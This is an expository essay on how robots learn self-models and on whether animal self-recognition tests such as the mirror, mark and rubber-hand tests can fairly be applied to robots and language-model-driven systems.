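Butz and colleagues expect a robot to learn how its actions affect its own body before it learns how they affect its surroundings, because the effects on its body are the easiest to predict. In *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested what a system gains by learning about itself first.

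The robot was a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. It lay on its back beneath a turning ring of coloured boxes, like a baby under a mobile, against a black background. A camera in its head recorded small colour images as its arms and hands moved in and out of view. The robot babbled by choosing random target positions for each hand, and a standard controller moved the hand to each target. Twenty times a second, the system received an image and the positions and velocities of 23 joints.

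The lower of its two layers, the correlation layer, has to compress all this into two codes, which are short lists of numbers, and then reconstruct it from them. The world code receives only the image and has to help redraw it. The self code receives the image and the joint readings, in proportions that vary at random, and has to reproduce both.

This requirement is what separates the robot from the mobile. A code that must reproduce the joint readings is best off keeping the parts of the image that vary with the joints, such as the arms. The mobile turns in the same way whatever the joints do, so information about it is no help. To redraw the image, the system uses a mask, *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

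image = *m* × (picture from the self code) + (1 − *m*) × (picture from the world code)

The pixels are not labelled during training. Training reduces the errors in the redrawn image and joint readings, and discourages sudden jumps in the self code. For the first 10,000 rounds, Manneschi and colleagues switched the world code off, so the system had to redraw the scene as well as it could from the self code alone. They then trained both codes together, up to 100,000 rounds.

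They scored the result against the simulator's record of which pixels belonged to the robot. The self code learned a rough outline of the body in the first stage, and its accuracy jumped when the world code became active and took over representing the mobile. After training, the system redrew the robot's body about as accurately from joint readings alone as from joint readings and camera images together, and only slightly less accurately from camera images alone.

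The world code also included part of the robot's torso. The torso hardly moves while the arms babble, so it is easy to reconstruct without information about the joints. A method that identifies the body by looking for what varies with the joints will tend to misclassify still parts of the body as background.

The upper layer predicts how the self code will change. It is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that takes the current self code and the intended hand movement and outputs the code's rate of change. Adding up these changes step by step gives a forecast of the code, which the lower layer can turn back into joint readings and pictures. The forecasts of joint readings were reasonably accurate for about 20 steps. After that, they usually had the direction of movement right but tended to underestimate its size. Even 100 steps ahead, the predicted pictures were right for close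 to 90 per cent of pixels.

In the standard version, Manneschi and colleagues trained the correlation layer and froze it before training the predictive layer. They compared this with five alternatives.

| Change to the standard training | Separating the body from the scene | Predicting future joint readings |
|---|---|---|
| Train the self and world codes together from the start | Fails, because the world code redraws nearly everything | Adequate |
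| Train both layers together from the start | Less accurate when only the camera is available | About the same |
| Let prediction errors adjust the whole system | More accurate | More accurate |
| Withhold the joint readings | Much worse | Much worse |
| Withhold the joint readings and let prediction errors adjust the whole system | Poor | Surprisingly good |

There is good reason to train the self code before the world code. Otherwise, the world code learns to compress the whole image before the self code has learned how the image relates to the joints, and the two codes don't divide the image usefully between them.

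The main reason to finish the correlation layer before the predictive one is that it saves computation. The standard version, which does this, needed about 98 per cent fewer arithmetic operations than the version in which prediction errors adjusted the whole system, but it was less accurate on both measures. Manneschi and colleagues describe scaffolded learning as "faster and better", but their comparisons support "faster" much more clearly than "better".

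The table also shows that a system can forecast its own joint readings fairly well without being able to pick its body out of the scene, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that it can distinguish itself from the world.

The engineers built in some of the distinction between self and non-self by creating two codes and assigning one to the joints. Manneschi and colleagues similarly describe the system as extending the self from joint signals, if those are already accepted as part of the self, to parts of the camera image. The simulation also included nothing to test the boundary of the self, such as a stick in the robot's hand. The stick would move with the joints as reliably as the fingers do, so the correlation layer would probably class it as self.

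The predictive layer produces the forecasts that a comparator would use, but the robot in the experiment didn't compare them with what happened to judge whether it or something else had caused the result. Manneschi and colleagues therefore suggest only that the layer provides the foundations for a sense of agency.

### Learning the shape of the body

A self-model is a robot's learned internal model of its own body and how it moves. The best-known early example belonged to a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. The robot made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several candidate models that could explain the result. It then chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because testing it would eliminate the most candidates. In Khvatov's terms, these movements were epistemic actions. Once the robot had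 a good model, it used the model to work out how to walk.

The researchers then removed part of a leg. The old model's predictions failed, so the robot revised the model and used it to find a different gait. Its self-models were crude. Columbia Engineering, where Lipson now works, likens them to stick figures.

Lipson's laboratory later did something similar with a robot arm. The researchers replaced one of its parts with a deformed one, and the arm learned a new self-model. Columbia Engineering's *Unshackling Robots* reports that it then resumed picking up and placing objects "with little loss of performance".

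A robot can recover from damage without having a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides recovery methods into those in which the robot learns a model of its changed body and plans with it, and those in which it searches directly for commands that work, without modelling its body. Self-modelling can cope with larger changes, while the direct methods often depend on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the intact one. An observer might not be able to tell which method a robot used just by watching it limp, but engineers can check its program, which they can't do with an animal.

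Cameras made much more detailed models possible. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), also from Lipson's group, replaced the stick figure with a solid shape. Its network takes a set of joint angles and a point in space, and predicts whether the robot's body would occupy that point. According to Neuroscience News' *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself*, the robot learned this in about three hours, and the model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the robot's workspace. When the researchers displayed the model, they saw what Lipson called a "gently flickering cloud" that followed the robot as it moved.

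That robot needed five calibrated depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson used only one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). An arm with four joints moved at random while the camera took 12,000 images, each 100 by 100 pixels. The network learned the arm's three-dimensional shape from these flat images by predicting the arm's silhouette from its joint angles, comparing the prediction with the real silhouette, and adjusting itself to reduce the error.

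The arm could use the model in reverse to find joint angles that would put its tip at a chosen point. It traced a spiral in the air, and it planned a path around obstacles by checking whether any part of its predicted body would overlap them. The engineers had to supply the obstacles' positions and sizes.

Hu and colleagues also replaced a link of the arm with a bent one. The model's predicted silhouettes no longer matched the camera images, but retraining it on new images restored its accuracy. The simple comparator attributes a mismatch to something outside the robot, whereas a robot with a damaged arm has to attribute it to a change in its own body. A lasting error that appears whenever one joint moves suggests such a change, while a brief error suggests an outside event. But a knocked camera could also cause a lasting error, so a robot without human help would have to work out which had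 happened.

Lipson calls self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", according to Columbia Engineering. This is defensible in the functional sense, because facts about the robot's body guide what it does. But nothing in the learned shape marks it as the robot's own. The same network could learn the shape of a different arm if it received that arm's joint angles. The model is a *self*-model because engineers connected the network to this arm's joints and motors.

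Hu and colleagues also settled in advance which part of the picture was the robot. Their method depends on clean silhouettes taken against a white background, with nothing else in view, so the robot does not have to identify which body is its own. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes this dependence and tests the method in cluttered and noisy scenes, with extra processing to clean up the images.

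### Finding one's body among others

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) took on that problem in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*. This group, which is separate from Lipson's, used a real Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints and a camera in front of it. Each image showed the robot and a person, and software extracted their outlines without labeling which was the robot's.

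The robot's joint angles at a given moment should match one of the two outlines in the image from that moment, but they are unlikely to match any outline from another moment, when the robot was in a different pose. During training, the system learns to give high scores to joint angles and images from the same moment and low scores to pairs from different moments. It can do this reliably only by using the outline that changes with the joints, so it learns to pick out the robot without labels showing which outline is the robot's.

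On new images it chose correctly 99.69 per cent of the time. A robot looks different from a person, so Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the other body was an identical robot. Accuracy was still 99.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Four general-purpose AI models given the same scenes and joint angles scored between 49 and 62 per cent with the identical robot. They had no special training for the task, so their scores mainly show that general knowledge of what robots look like is not enough.

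The system then learned a three-dimensional self-model from the outlines it had chosen. To test how much the model depended on correct choices, Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the outlines and measured the overlap between the predicted and true silhouettes, where 1 is a perfect match. With every outline correct, the overlap was 0.90. With 90 per cent correct, it was 0.87, and a faint extra body began to appear where the other figure stood. With half correct, it fell to 0.11.

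With the self-model, the real robot touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When it had to pass its arm through a round hole in a board to reach the lamp, it succeeded in 10 of 14 set-ups. The model represents shape but not weight or balance, so the robot needed external support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

Chen and colleagues define the self operationally, as the visible body whose appearance changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. This definition handles the doctor's-arm case well. If somebody lifted the robot's arm, the joint sensors would register the new position, the outline would still match, and the robot would still identify the body as its own. For the same reason, the system can't distinguish a movement the robot made from one that somebody forced on it. It compares what the camera records with the sensed position of the joints and doesn't use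 the robot's movement commands.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a good fit to images doesn't establish that a self-model has the joints right, since a flexible network can produce the correct silhouette without representing where each joint is or how it turns. Their own model explicitly estimates the axis of each joint, using a few measured positions of the arm's tip as well as images. On a real arm with six joints, its median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard description of the arm.

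## Robots given the animal tests

Engineers have put robots in front of mirrors, stuck marks on their faces and given them fake hands. The same people often design both the test and the robot, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what they built in, what the robot learned, and how it would have behaved if it had failed. Two machines from the 1940s illustrate this problem.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

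By 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had built two small wheeled robots named Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Holland uses Walter's papers to explain how they worked in *The first biologically inspired robots*. In the dark, one motor drove the tortoise slowly forward while another kept turning its front wheel and photocell, so that it moved in loops and scanned the room. When the photocell detected a moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the tortoise drove towards the light.

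Walter had wired a small lamp to his robot tortoise's steering motor to show when the motor was on. In front of a mirror, the photocell detected the lamp's reflection and stopped the motor, which put out the lamp. With the light gone, the motor started again and relit the lamp, so the tortoise flickered and jigged. Walter wrote in 1950 that a biologist who saw an animal do this "would be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition".

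The robot tortoise had learned nothing and had no record of its own body. Walter also noted that a white surface could set off the same behaviour. This counts against his interpretation, because a white surface reflects light but shows no image for the tortoise to recognise.

When two tortoises met, each was attracted by the other's lamp and turned off its own. The resulting dance resembled the one a tortoise performed in front of a mirror, but an observer could tell the two apart. Nothing in the tortoise used that difference, so it did not meet Khvatov's definition of self-representation.

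It isn't certain that the mirror dance happened as Walter described it. Holland examined a photograph of Elsie at a mirror, with a candle on her back that traced her path. The candle was much brighter than her lamp and, unlike the lamp, stayed lit when the steering stopped. Holland thinks the trace probably shows Elsie approaching the candle's reflection, bumping into the mirror and backing away. The web page *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* also reports, second-hand, a Bristol laboratory's remark that its replica tortoises could not satisfactorily reproduce the behaviour.

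### Nico's three explanations

Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale with the proportions of a one-year-old, did learn something before it met a mirror. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other*", wanted to show that a robot could identify its reflection by matching movements, without the social understanding that Gallup thought necessary. They gave Nico three possible explanations for any object in view:

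- **Inanimate:** the object appears to move only now and then, at random.
- **Self:** whether the object moves depends on whether Nico's own motors are running.
- **Animate other:** the object moves as Nico would, but its "motors" are hidden, so Nico has to infer when they are running.

Gold and Scassellati also supplied the software that found and tracked objects, but Nico had to learn the probabilities. It started with each probability at 0.5 and watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. By the end, it had learned that its arm appeared to move in about 73 per cent of observations when its motors were running and 11 per cent when they were not. The figure for inanimate objects was 2 per cent.

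A single observation shows how Nico used these numbers. Nico starts by giving "inanimate" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other explanations 0.1. Suppose an object moves while Nico's motors are running. Nico multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing that movement:

| Explanation | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate | 0.8 × 0.02 | 0.016 | 12% |
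| Self | 0.1 × 0.73 | 0.073 | 56% |
| Animate other | 0.1 × 0.42 | 0.042 | 32% |

The 0.42 is the average of 0.73 and 0.11, which assumes that the other agent is equally likely to be moving or at rest. Nico makes about nine observations a second, so the probabilities can change quickly. If the object moves while Nico's motors are off, the "self" explanation becomes less probable, because under that explanation the chance of such movement is only 11 per cent.

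Gold and Scassellati ran the whole experiment 20 times. Nico consistently classed its mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement. They also had Nico classify Gold for two minutes while he checked his watch, drank from a bottle and juggled, and Nico classed him as an "animate other". Nico would have failed if it had classed its reflection as somebody else or Gold as "self".

The juggling was a useful test because a constantly moving person will often move at the same time as the robot. But Nico's arm moved for only about one second in five, so Gold's movements during the pauses distinguished him from the robot. Someone who copied the arm closely would be harder to rule out. *Self-detection in robots* (Stoytchev, 2011) reports that a later version of the method still distinguished the robot from a person who tried to mimic it.

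In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati says that Nico uses "this dumb simple algorithm". The experiment supports Mitchell's kinaesthetic-visual matching because a very simple form of it was enough to label a reflection correctly, though the experiment cannot show that animals do the same. Nico applies the label without any record of what it looks like, so it could not recognise itself in a still photograph, which the cleaner wrasse seems to do. The experiment also did not test whether Nico could use the reflection to find anything on its own body.

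### An arm on television

Alexander Stoytchev's robot used timing more precisely. It was an industrial arm with six coloured markers, and a camera tracked whether each marker was moving. The robot made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes and measured the delay between each command and the next movement it saw. The most common delays clustered around an average of about 1.03 seconds.

The robot then had to sort the markers into "self" and "other". It counted a movement as timely if the delay was within 25 per cent of the learned value, which is between about 0.78 and 1.29 seconds. For each marker it calculated two fractions:

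- necessity = timely movements ÷ commands
- sufficiency = timely movements ÷ all the marker's movements

A marker counted as "self" only if both fractions were above 0.75. The robot needs both because a marker on a curtain flapping in the wind could pass one of them by chance. If the robot gives ten commands and the curtain starts to move 40 times, including once at the right moment after each command, the marker's necessity is 1 but its sufficiency is only 0.25, so the robot correctly rejects it.

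This scheme failed to recognise some parts of the robot. Some commands moved only the wrist or elbow, so the shoulder markers often stayed still after a command and had a low necessity. Stoytchev therefore calculated necessity separately for each type of command and required a high value for at least one type. The robot then sorted the markers as follows.

| What the camera recorded | Markers sorted correctly |
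|---|---|
| The robot alone | 6 of 6 |
| A second robot making unrelated movements | 12 of 12 |
| Six fixed markers on the wall | 12 of 12 |
| A second robot copying the first, 0.66 seconds later | 12 of 12 |
| The robot's own image on a television | 5 of 6 television markers |

Stoytchev had only one robot arm, so he created the "second robot" by flipping a recording of the arm and pasting it beside the original. This still gave the robot a distractor built just like itself.

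In the test with the copying robot, the sorting program scored perfectly, but Stoytchev had given it the correct delay. When the robot tried to learn its delay while the other one copied it, it settled on 1.36 seconds, between its own delay and its imitator's. With the same 25 per cent tolerance, the program would have counted movements as timely if they came after about 1.02 to 1.70 seconds. Both robots' typical delays lie close to the edges of that range, so the robot might well have failed to recognise its own markers. Stoytchev left the method unchanged, because nobody is likely to copy a robot continuously while it learns.

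On television, three of the six markers at first fell below the threshold for sufficiency. The screen was too small to show the whole arm in every position, so some markers kept disappearing. Stoytchev changed the formula to count a marker's movements after a command only if the marker was visible in at least 80 per cent of the frames just after that command. Five markers then passed. The yellow one still failed, with a sufficiency of 0.64, because on the screen it looked much like the wall behind it.

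Both changes to the formulas make sense, because the hand still exists when it is hidden. But Stoytchev made the second change after seeing the failure, then scored the same recording again. Five out of six is therefore a weaker result than the same score on a new recording with the formula fixed in advance.

The television picture was live. If it had lagged by much more than a quarter of a second, most of the movements on the screen would have come too late, and the robot would have classed its own image as "other".

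Stoytchev calls this self-detection and says self-recognition would need a much more detailed representation of the body. His robot also illustrates a problem described in the previous section. If somebody else kept moving the arm without a command, the sufficiency of its markers would fall until the robot no longer classed them as its own.

### Prediction at the mirror and a sticker on the face

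Pablo Lanillos and his colleagues have built robots that use more than timing. *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, by Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, describes a humanoid that combines vision, touch and proprioception to tell whether the source of a sensory change is on its own body or outside it while it interacts with objects.

Butz, Lanillos and colleagues describe a later robot, by Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, that learns in front of a mirror. A neural network learns how the robot's actions change the motion in its camera image. The robot compares the motion the network predicts with the motion the camera records, and if they match, it classifies the moving figure as itself. When it faces a person or another robot, the prediction error rises and the robot lowers its estimate of how likely it is to be looking at itself.

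This robot requires a closer match than Nico did, because it predicts how the image should move, while Nico registered only whether something moved. A person who waved at the right moment but in the wrong direction could satisfy Nico's rule for a while and still produce a large error in this robot's predictions. The robot would fail if it could not predict its own reflection, or if it predicted another robot's movements equally well. It has to move for the comparison to mean much, because a robot that stays still will predict no movement, which is correct for any motionless figure.

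None of these mirror experiments required the robot to find a mark. Hoffmann and colleagues built a humanoid that takes a test closer to Gallup's. As Butz and colleagues explain, it uses two neural networks: one learns what the robot looks like, and the other learns how to reach for parts of its face. When someone puts a coloured sticker on its face, the first network predicts that patch of the image badly, and the large error triggers a reach towards the corresponding place on the face.

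The robot does more than Nico because it matches a place in the mirror to a place on its body. It would have failed if it had ignored the sticker, missed it, or reached for the mirror, as the marmosets did when they tried to eat chocolate cream off the glass. A robot that reached for its face whenever it saw a mirror would also fail, even if it sometimes touched the sticker.

However, nobody had taught Gallup's chimpanzees to touch unusual spots, whereas the robot reaches for the sticker because its engineers programmed it to reach for patches it predicts badly. A shadow or a scratch on the mirror might therefore make it reach too. Another useful control would be to put the sticker on a second, identical robot. If the first robot reached for its own clean face, it would be responding to an unexpected face rather than to a change in its own.

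### A rubber hand for a robot

Hinz and colleagues gave a robot a version of the rubber-hand illusion in 2018, using vision, proprioception and touch. The robot estimated the position of its hand by reducing its prediction errors (see the previous section). When the experimenters gave it conflicting information about a fake hand, its estimate moved towards it. Butz and colleagues compare this drift with the drift in people, after scaling both for distance.

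The engineers did not program the drift as a separate response, but their rule for combining conflicting signals made some drift almost inevitable. The drift's occurrence is therefore less informative than how closely its size and pattern match human data.

Hinz and colleagues took the pattern as evidence that people combine prediction errors instead of choosing between two hypotheses about where the hand is. Results from macaques reaching with a hidden arm suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because the animals' reaching errors stopped growing once the seen arm was too far from the felt one. A robot that always combined the seen and felt positions would keep drifting further as the distance grew. Testing robots and people over a wide range of distances would show whether this simple rule fails.

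Another test is to apply the strokes out of sync, which weakens or abolishes the illusion in people. If a robot's position estimate moved as far as it does with matched strokes, the robot would have reproduced the position error but not the illusion's dependence on touch.

Even a perfect match in drift would not show that the robot registered the fake hand as its own, because drift and reported ownership do not always occur together in people. Butz and colleagues suggest a test that would come closer to showing this. Statistical models that estimate the probability that sight and touch have a common cause can account for people's ratings of ownership, especially when the models use the timing of the strokes. A robot could calculate the same probability, and researchers could check whether it rises and falls with human ratings. The robot would then at least have separate estimates of where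 its hand is and whether the hand it sees is its own.

### How to test a robot's sense of agency

The robot Nico and Stoytchev's robot arm already answer a simple version of the question "did I do it?" by using their motor activity to sort what their cameras record. Butz and colleagues list several more specific measures from research on people and suggest that researchers could use them to test robots, though each would need some adapting.

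In one experiment, a person uses a pen to control a coloured dot on a screen. Controlling the dot makes the hand and the dot each seem closer to the other. If the experimenter reverses the dot's direction, the person's sense of agency decreases. Butz and colleagues suggest that the equivalent in a robot would be a change in prediction error. They also suggest displacing the dot and measuring whether the robot's estimate of its hand position shifts with it.

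Prediction error is easy to measure, but it may reflect practice more than control. A robot using a reversed dot for the first time will predict its movement badly until it has practised enough, even though it controls the dot as fully as it did the normal one. A better test would let the robot practise with both dots, then check whether it can tell either one from a recording of its own earlier movements. This would resemble the cursor tests with chimpanzees and monkeys.

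Temporal binding is harder to test in robots. People tend to perceive the time between an action and its effect as shorter when the action goes as planned. Butz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could assess this in a robot only indirectly, through its processing time and the complexity of its computations. But a robot with an accurate clock need not misjudge the interval, and a faster computer would shorten the robot's processing time without changing its agency.

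Their most promising proposal combines ownership and agency. A robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and has only a poor sense of where its own arm is. A hammer appears above one arm. The robot can raise a finger, see which arm responds, and pull its arm away only if the hammer is above that one.

A robot would fail if it always pulled away or if it stayed still under the hammer. A robot that guessed among three arms would identify its own a third of the time. The finger movement is also an epistemic action in Khvatov's sense, since its purpose is to find something out. The movement would be stronger evidence if the robot worked out for itself that moving a finger would help. If its program included the instruction "when unsure, raise a finger", the experiment would show only that the robot had followed the instruction.

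### A language model inside a robot

*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tests a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, could also process images. It is now old, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

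The researchers connected the model to a wheeled robot about half a metre long. The model received camera images, distances to nearby obstacles, readings of the robot's position, speed and acceleration, and a summary of its own earlier answers. It had to use these inputs to state what kind of thing it was, its size, how it moved and what surrounded it.

The prompt avoided technical words that might give away the answer, so "sensors" became "sources of information". It showed the required format with a deliberately absurd example, a blue flying whale, and did not allow the model to answer "unknown". A separate navigation program, not the model, drove the robot for three and a half minutes.

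Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report 657 observations, but they also say they kept one sample a second, which would give about 210. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 using written criteria.

| What the model had to describe | Average score out of 5 | Example or detail |
|---|---|---|
| What it was | 3.27 | Began with "static sensing unit", later "mobile indoor robot" |
| Its size | 3.14 | Length, height and width wrong by 41 to 56 per cent |
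| How it moved | 3.37 | Scores settled after about 100 observations |
| Its surroundings | 2.59 | No clear improvement over time |

The judge was also Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have shared the mistakes of the model it was judging. Some of the criteria are also odd. An average of 3.14 for size seems generous when the estimates were wrong by about half. To get full marks for saying what it was, the model had to name the exact make of robot. This tests product knowledge, which isn't necessary for a minimal self, since no animal needs to know the name of its species to have one.

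The researchers also removed inputs one at a time. Without the summary of earlier answers, scores swung between 0 and 5. Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as an inspection drone. Removing the distance sensor, motion readings or acceleration readings made little difference.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute this last result to overlap between the sensors, which could make up for each other. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a model trained on many pictures taken by robots could infer from a low view across a gym floor what kind of machine was carrying the camera. It would then have little need for readings from the robot's body. By contrast, the simulated infant under a mobile became much worse at separating its body from the scene when it lost its joint readings.

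They also used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly variables influence one another. They concluded that the model's identification of itself shaped its understanding of its movement more than the reverse. But researchers using this method specify the links in advance, and a good fit does not prove that the influence runs in the direction they chose. The scores they analysed also came from the same judge.

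The biggest problem is that the task never required the model to distinguish itself from anything else. The prompt asked the model what it was and supplied one set of sensor readings. If the researchers had secretly sent readings from a different robot, the model would presumably have described that robot as itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that the system clearly reaches the first level of the psychologist Philippe Rochat's scale of self-awareness, which they define as telling self-generated events from external ones. Their experiment doesn't show that the system can do this, because the model caused none of the robot's movements and received no readings from another source that it had to reject.

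A better test would give the model control of a robot and show it two camera feeds, one from that robot and one from an identical robot nearby. The model could move its robot and see which view changed. It would fail if it picked out its own robot's feed no more than half the time. The general-purpose AI models that Chen and colleagues tested with two identical robots did little better than that.

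### Obstacles, openings and the results so far

None of the robots in these experiments had to notice that its own weight was holding down something it was trying to lift, as the elephants and dogs did on their mats. The task would be a good test for robots that learn the shape of their bodies from images. Such a robot could predict that its arm would hit a wall, but a model of shape alone doesn't include weight, so it couldn't explain why the mat wouldn't move. The robot would fail if it kept pulling instead of stepping off. As with the dogs, the experimenters should sometimes attach the object to the ground instead of the mat, to check that the robot steps off only when this would help.

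Chen and colleagues' humanoid came closer to a gap test when it passed its arm through a round hole to reach a lamp, but it did not have to choose between openings or refuse one that was too small. The task would be more like the animal experiments if it had a second, larger hole that did not lead to the lamp, or if the robot's arm were fitted with a bulky sleeve.

| Test | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
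| Response to a mirror | Grey Walter's tortoises | Not a pass, since a white surface could produce the same response |
| Telling a reflection from other people | Nico | Passed in 20 repeated experiments |
| Finding itself on television | Stoytchev's arm | Partly passed, with five of six markers after a change to the formula |
| Telling a reflection from people and other robots | Robot by Lanillos, Pages and Cheng | Passed, using prediction error |
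| Mark test | Humanoid by Hoffmann and colleagues | Passed, with a built-in link between an unexpected patch and reaching |
| Rubber-hand illusion | Robot by Hinz and colleagues | Partly passed, because its position estimate drifted but drift does not establish ownership |
| Sense of agency | Nico and Stoytchev's arm | Partly passed, by linking movements they saw to their own motor activity |
| Describing itself from sensor readings | Wheeled robot with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Partly passed, but with no test of self against other |
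| Choosing an opening that fits | Humanoid by Chen and colleagues | Partly passed, by reaching through a hole without having to choose one |
| Recognising its body as an obstacle | None of these robots | Not part of these experiments |

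## Whether one yardstick can serve animals and robots

Suppose a fish and a robot both use a mirror to find a mark they can't see directly, and experimenters have ruled out the same simpler explanations for both. It would seem arbitrary to credit only the fish. Someone who accepts the behaviour as evidence only in living things has decided the answer before the experiment begins. Many people doubted that the cleaner wrasse had passed the mark test, and some of them probably objected more to the idea of a fish passing than to the controls. The obvious remedy is to score every subject by the same observable behaviour under the same controls.

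Common tests also let researchers learn about animals from robots. Nico, for example, showed how simple a mechanism can label a reflection correctly.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) came close to a common test in *MirrorBench*, where they gave the same simulated mirror task to people, to 18 AI models that process both images and text, and to a program that moved at random. Each subject saw a mirror, a body with a mark on it, and a hand that it could move one step at a time in six directions. A subject passed if it brought the hand close to the mark within a set number of steps.

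Guo and colleagues thought that earlier robot experiments had made the mirror test too easy, either by simplifying it or by giving the robots a lot of knowledge in advance. They therefore used four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it. The second level left out the reasoning steps, and the third also left out any mention of the mirror. At the hardest level, the instructions also didn't tell subjects that the mark was on their own body.

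People reached the mark every time. The most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached it 17 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for random movement. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The human participants' perfect score raises a doubt about what the task measures. They presumably knew that the body on the screen wasn't theirs, and they succeeded because they understood mirrors and could steer a hand. A model could match them in the same way, without taking the body to be its own. The task compares all the subjects fairly, but it compares their skill at steering by a reflection.

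### Passing because someone built it to pass

Passing a test is evidence of a capacity only if things without the capacity tend to fail. An engineer who knows the test can make a robot pass it whether or not the robot has the capacity, so the robot's pass is very weak evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that a subject has some capacity. Let *a* be the chance that a subject with the capacity passes, and *b* the chance that a subject without it passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

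probability after a pass = 0.2*a* ÷ (0.2*a* + 0.8*b*)

| Invented case | *a* | *b* | Calculation | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal that nobody prepared for the test | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04) | 0.75 |
| Machine built to pass the test | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.72) | about 0.21 |

A pass is 12 times as likely with the capacity as without it for the animal, but only about 1.06 times as likely for the machine, so the observer learns almost nothing from the machine's pass, even if the two performances look identical. This difference doesn't come from a prejudice against machines, because the observer began with the same 0.2 probability that each has the capacity. On these numbers, a failure by the machine would be more informative than a pass, because it would lower that probability to about 0.11.

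The roboticist Alan Winfield described an extreme case in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012). An engineer gives a robot a camera, a stored picture of its own mirror image, and a program that turns on a light when the camera's view matches the picture. When the robot faces a mirror, the light comes on to signal "that's me!" Winfield called this "trivially easy" and gave it as a reason for being sceptical of robots that pass the mirror test, although he found some of the work interesting.

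Pentti Haikonen, an engineer who works on machine consciousness, similarly argued that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, so a pass doesn't demonstrate self-consciousness. He then outlined a more complex machine that would also pass and that he thought might count as self-conscious.

People who build such robots share some of these doubts. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), by Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, proposes that a robot can partly pass the mirror test without being self-conscious. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) reports that the makers of one of the earliest self-recognising robots suggested the mirror test might measure only how well an agent adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

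None of this makes the test worthless for animals. The philosopher Leonard Dung discusses the same problem for tests of consciousness in *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness* (2023). He calls a machine "ad hoc" if somebody built it to pass a particular test although it clearly lacks what the test is meant to detect. He argues that a test can be legitimate even if ad hoc machines can pass it, since they could pass many, if not all, of the proposed tests.

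Dung suggests identifying ad hoc machines by analogy with ad hoc hypotheses, which people add to a theory only to save it from an awkward result. Philosophers of science distrust such hypotheses partly because they explain nothing else. The stored picture in Winfield's robot is similar because it does nothing except help the robot pass the test.

### Looking inside the machine

Winfield's own answer was to examine the mechanism. Engineers can do this because they built the robot and have its program. Anyone who knew how Grey Walter had wired his tortoises could have predicted that a white surface might set off their mirror dance. Animal researchers rarely have this advantage. They have found the neuron that quiets a cricket's hearing while it sings, but nobody has traced what happens in a chimpanzee's brain between seeing a red mark in a mirror and touching the mark.

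A pass is therefore the main evidence of what the chimpanzee's mechanism can do. Nico's engineers already knew how the robot's mechanism worked, so its pass mostly confirmed that the mechanism worked in practice.

Inspection is most useful when people wrote the program by hand. The makers of a trained neural network know how they trained it and can read every number in it, but they may not know what those numbers do together. If they don't, they have to experiment on the network much as a physiologist experiments on a brain, though unlike the physiologist they can copy it, run the same trial a thousand times and change one part at a time.

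Engineers testing a robot for a minimal self need to know what to look for. Winfield suggested that a system is minimally self-aware if it can monitor some internal property and react appropriately when it changes, as a robot does when it detects a low battery and goes to recharge. By this standard, a phone that dims its screen when its battery is low is minimally self-aware. Khvatov requires that the subject use a fact about its body or actions as a variable in its choices, which engineers can look for in a program. If a minimal self is the subjectivity of experience, as Zahavi holds, it is unclear what they should look for.

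### Evolved, trained and engineered passes

There is some reason to think an animal's pass is more genuine than a robot's, because the animal evolved and nobody designed it. Animals rarely meet upright mirrors, so natural selection can't have favoured chimpanzees for passing the mark test. Whatever they use to pass it presumably evolved for other purposes, so they are unlikely to have a special trick for finding marks in mirrors.

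But evolution can also produce a mechanism that does only one narrow job. Suppose an animal passed a test of agency if it responded less to sounds while singing. Crickets would pass easily, because they have a neuron that does almost exactly this. Passing would be no better evidence of a sense of agency in a cricket than in a robot with an equivalent circuit.

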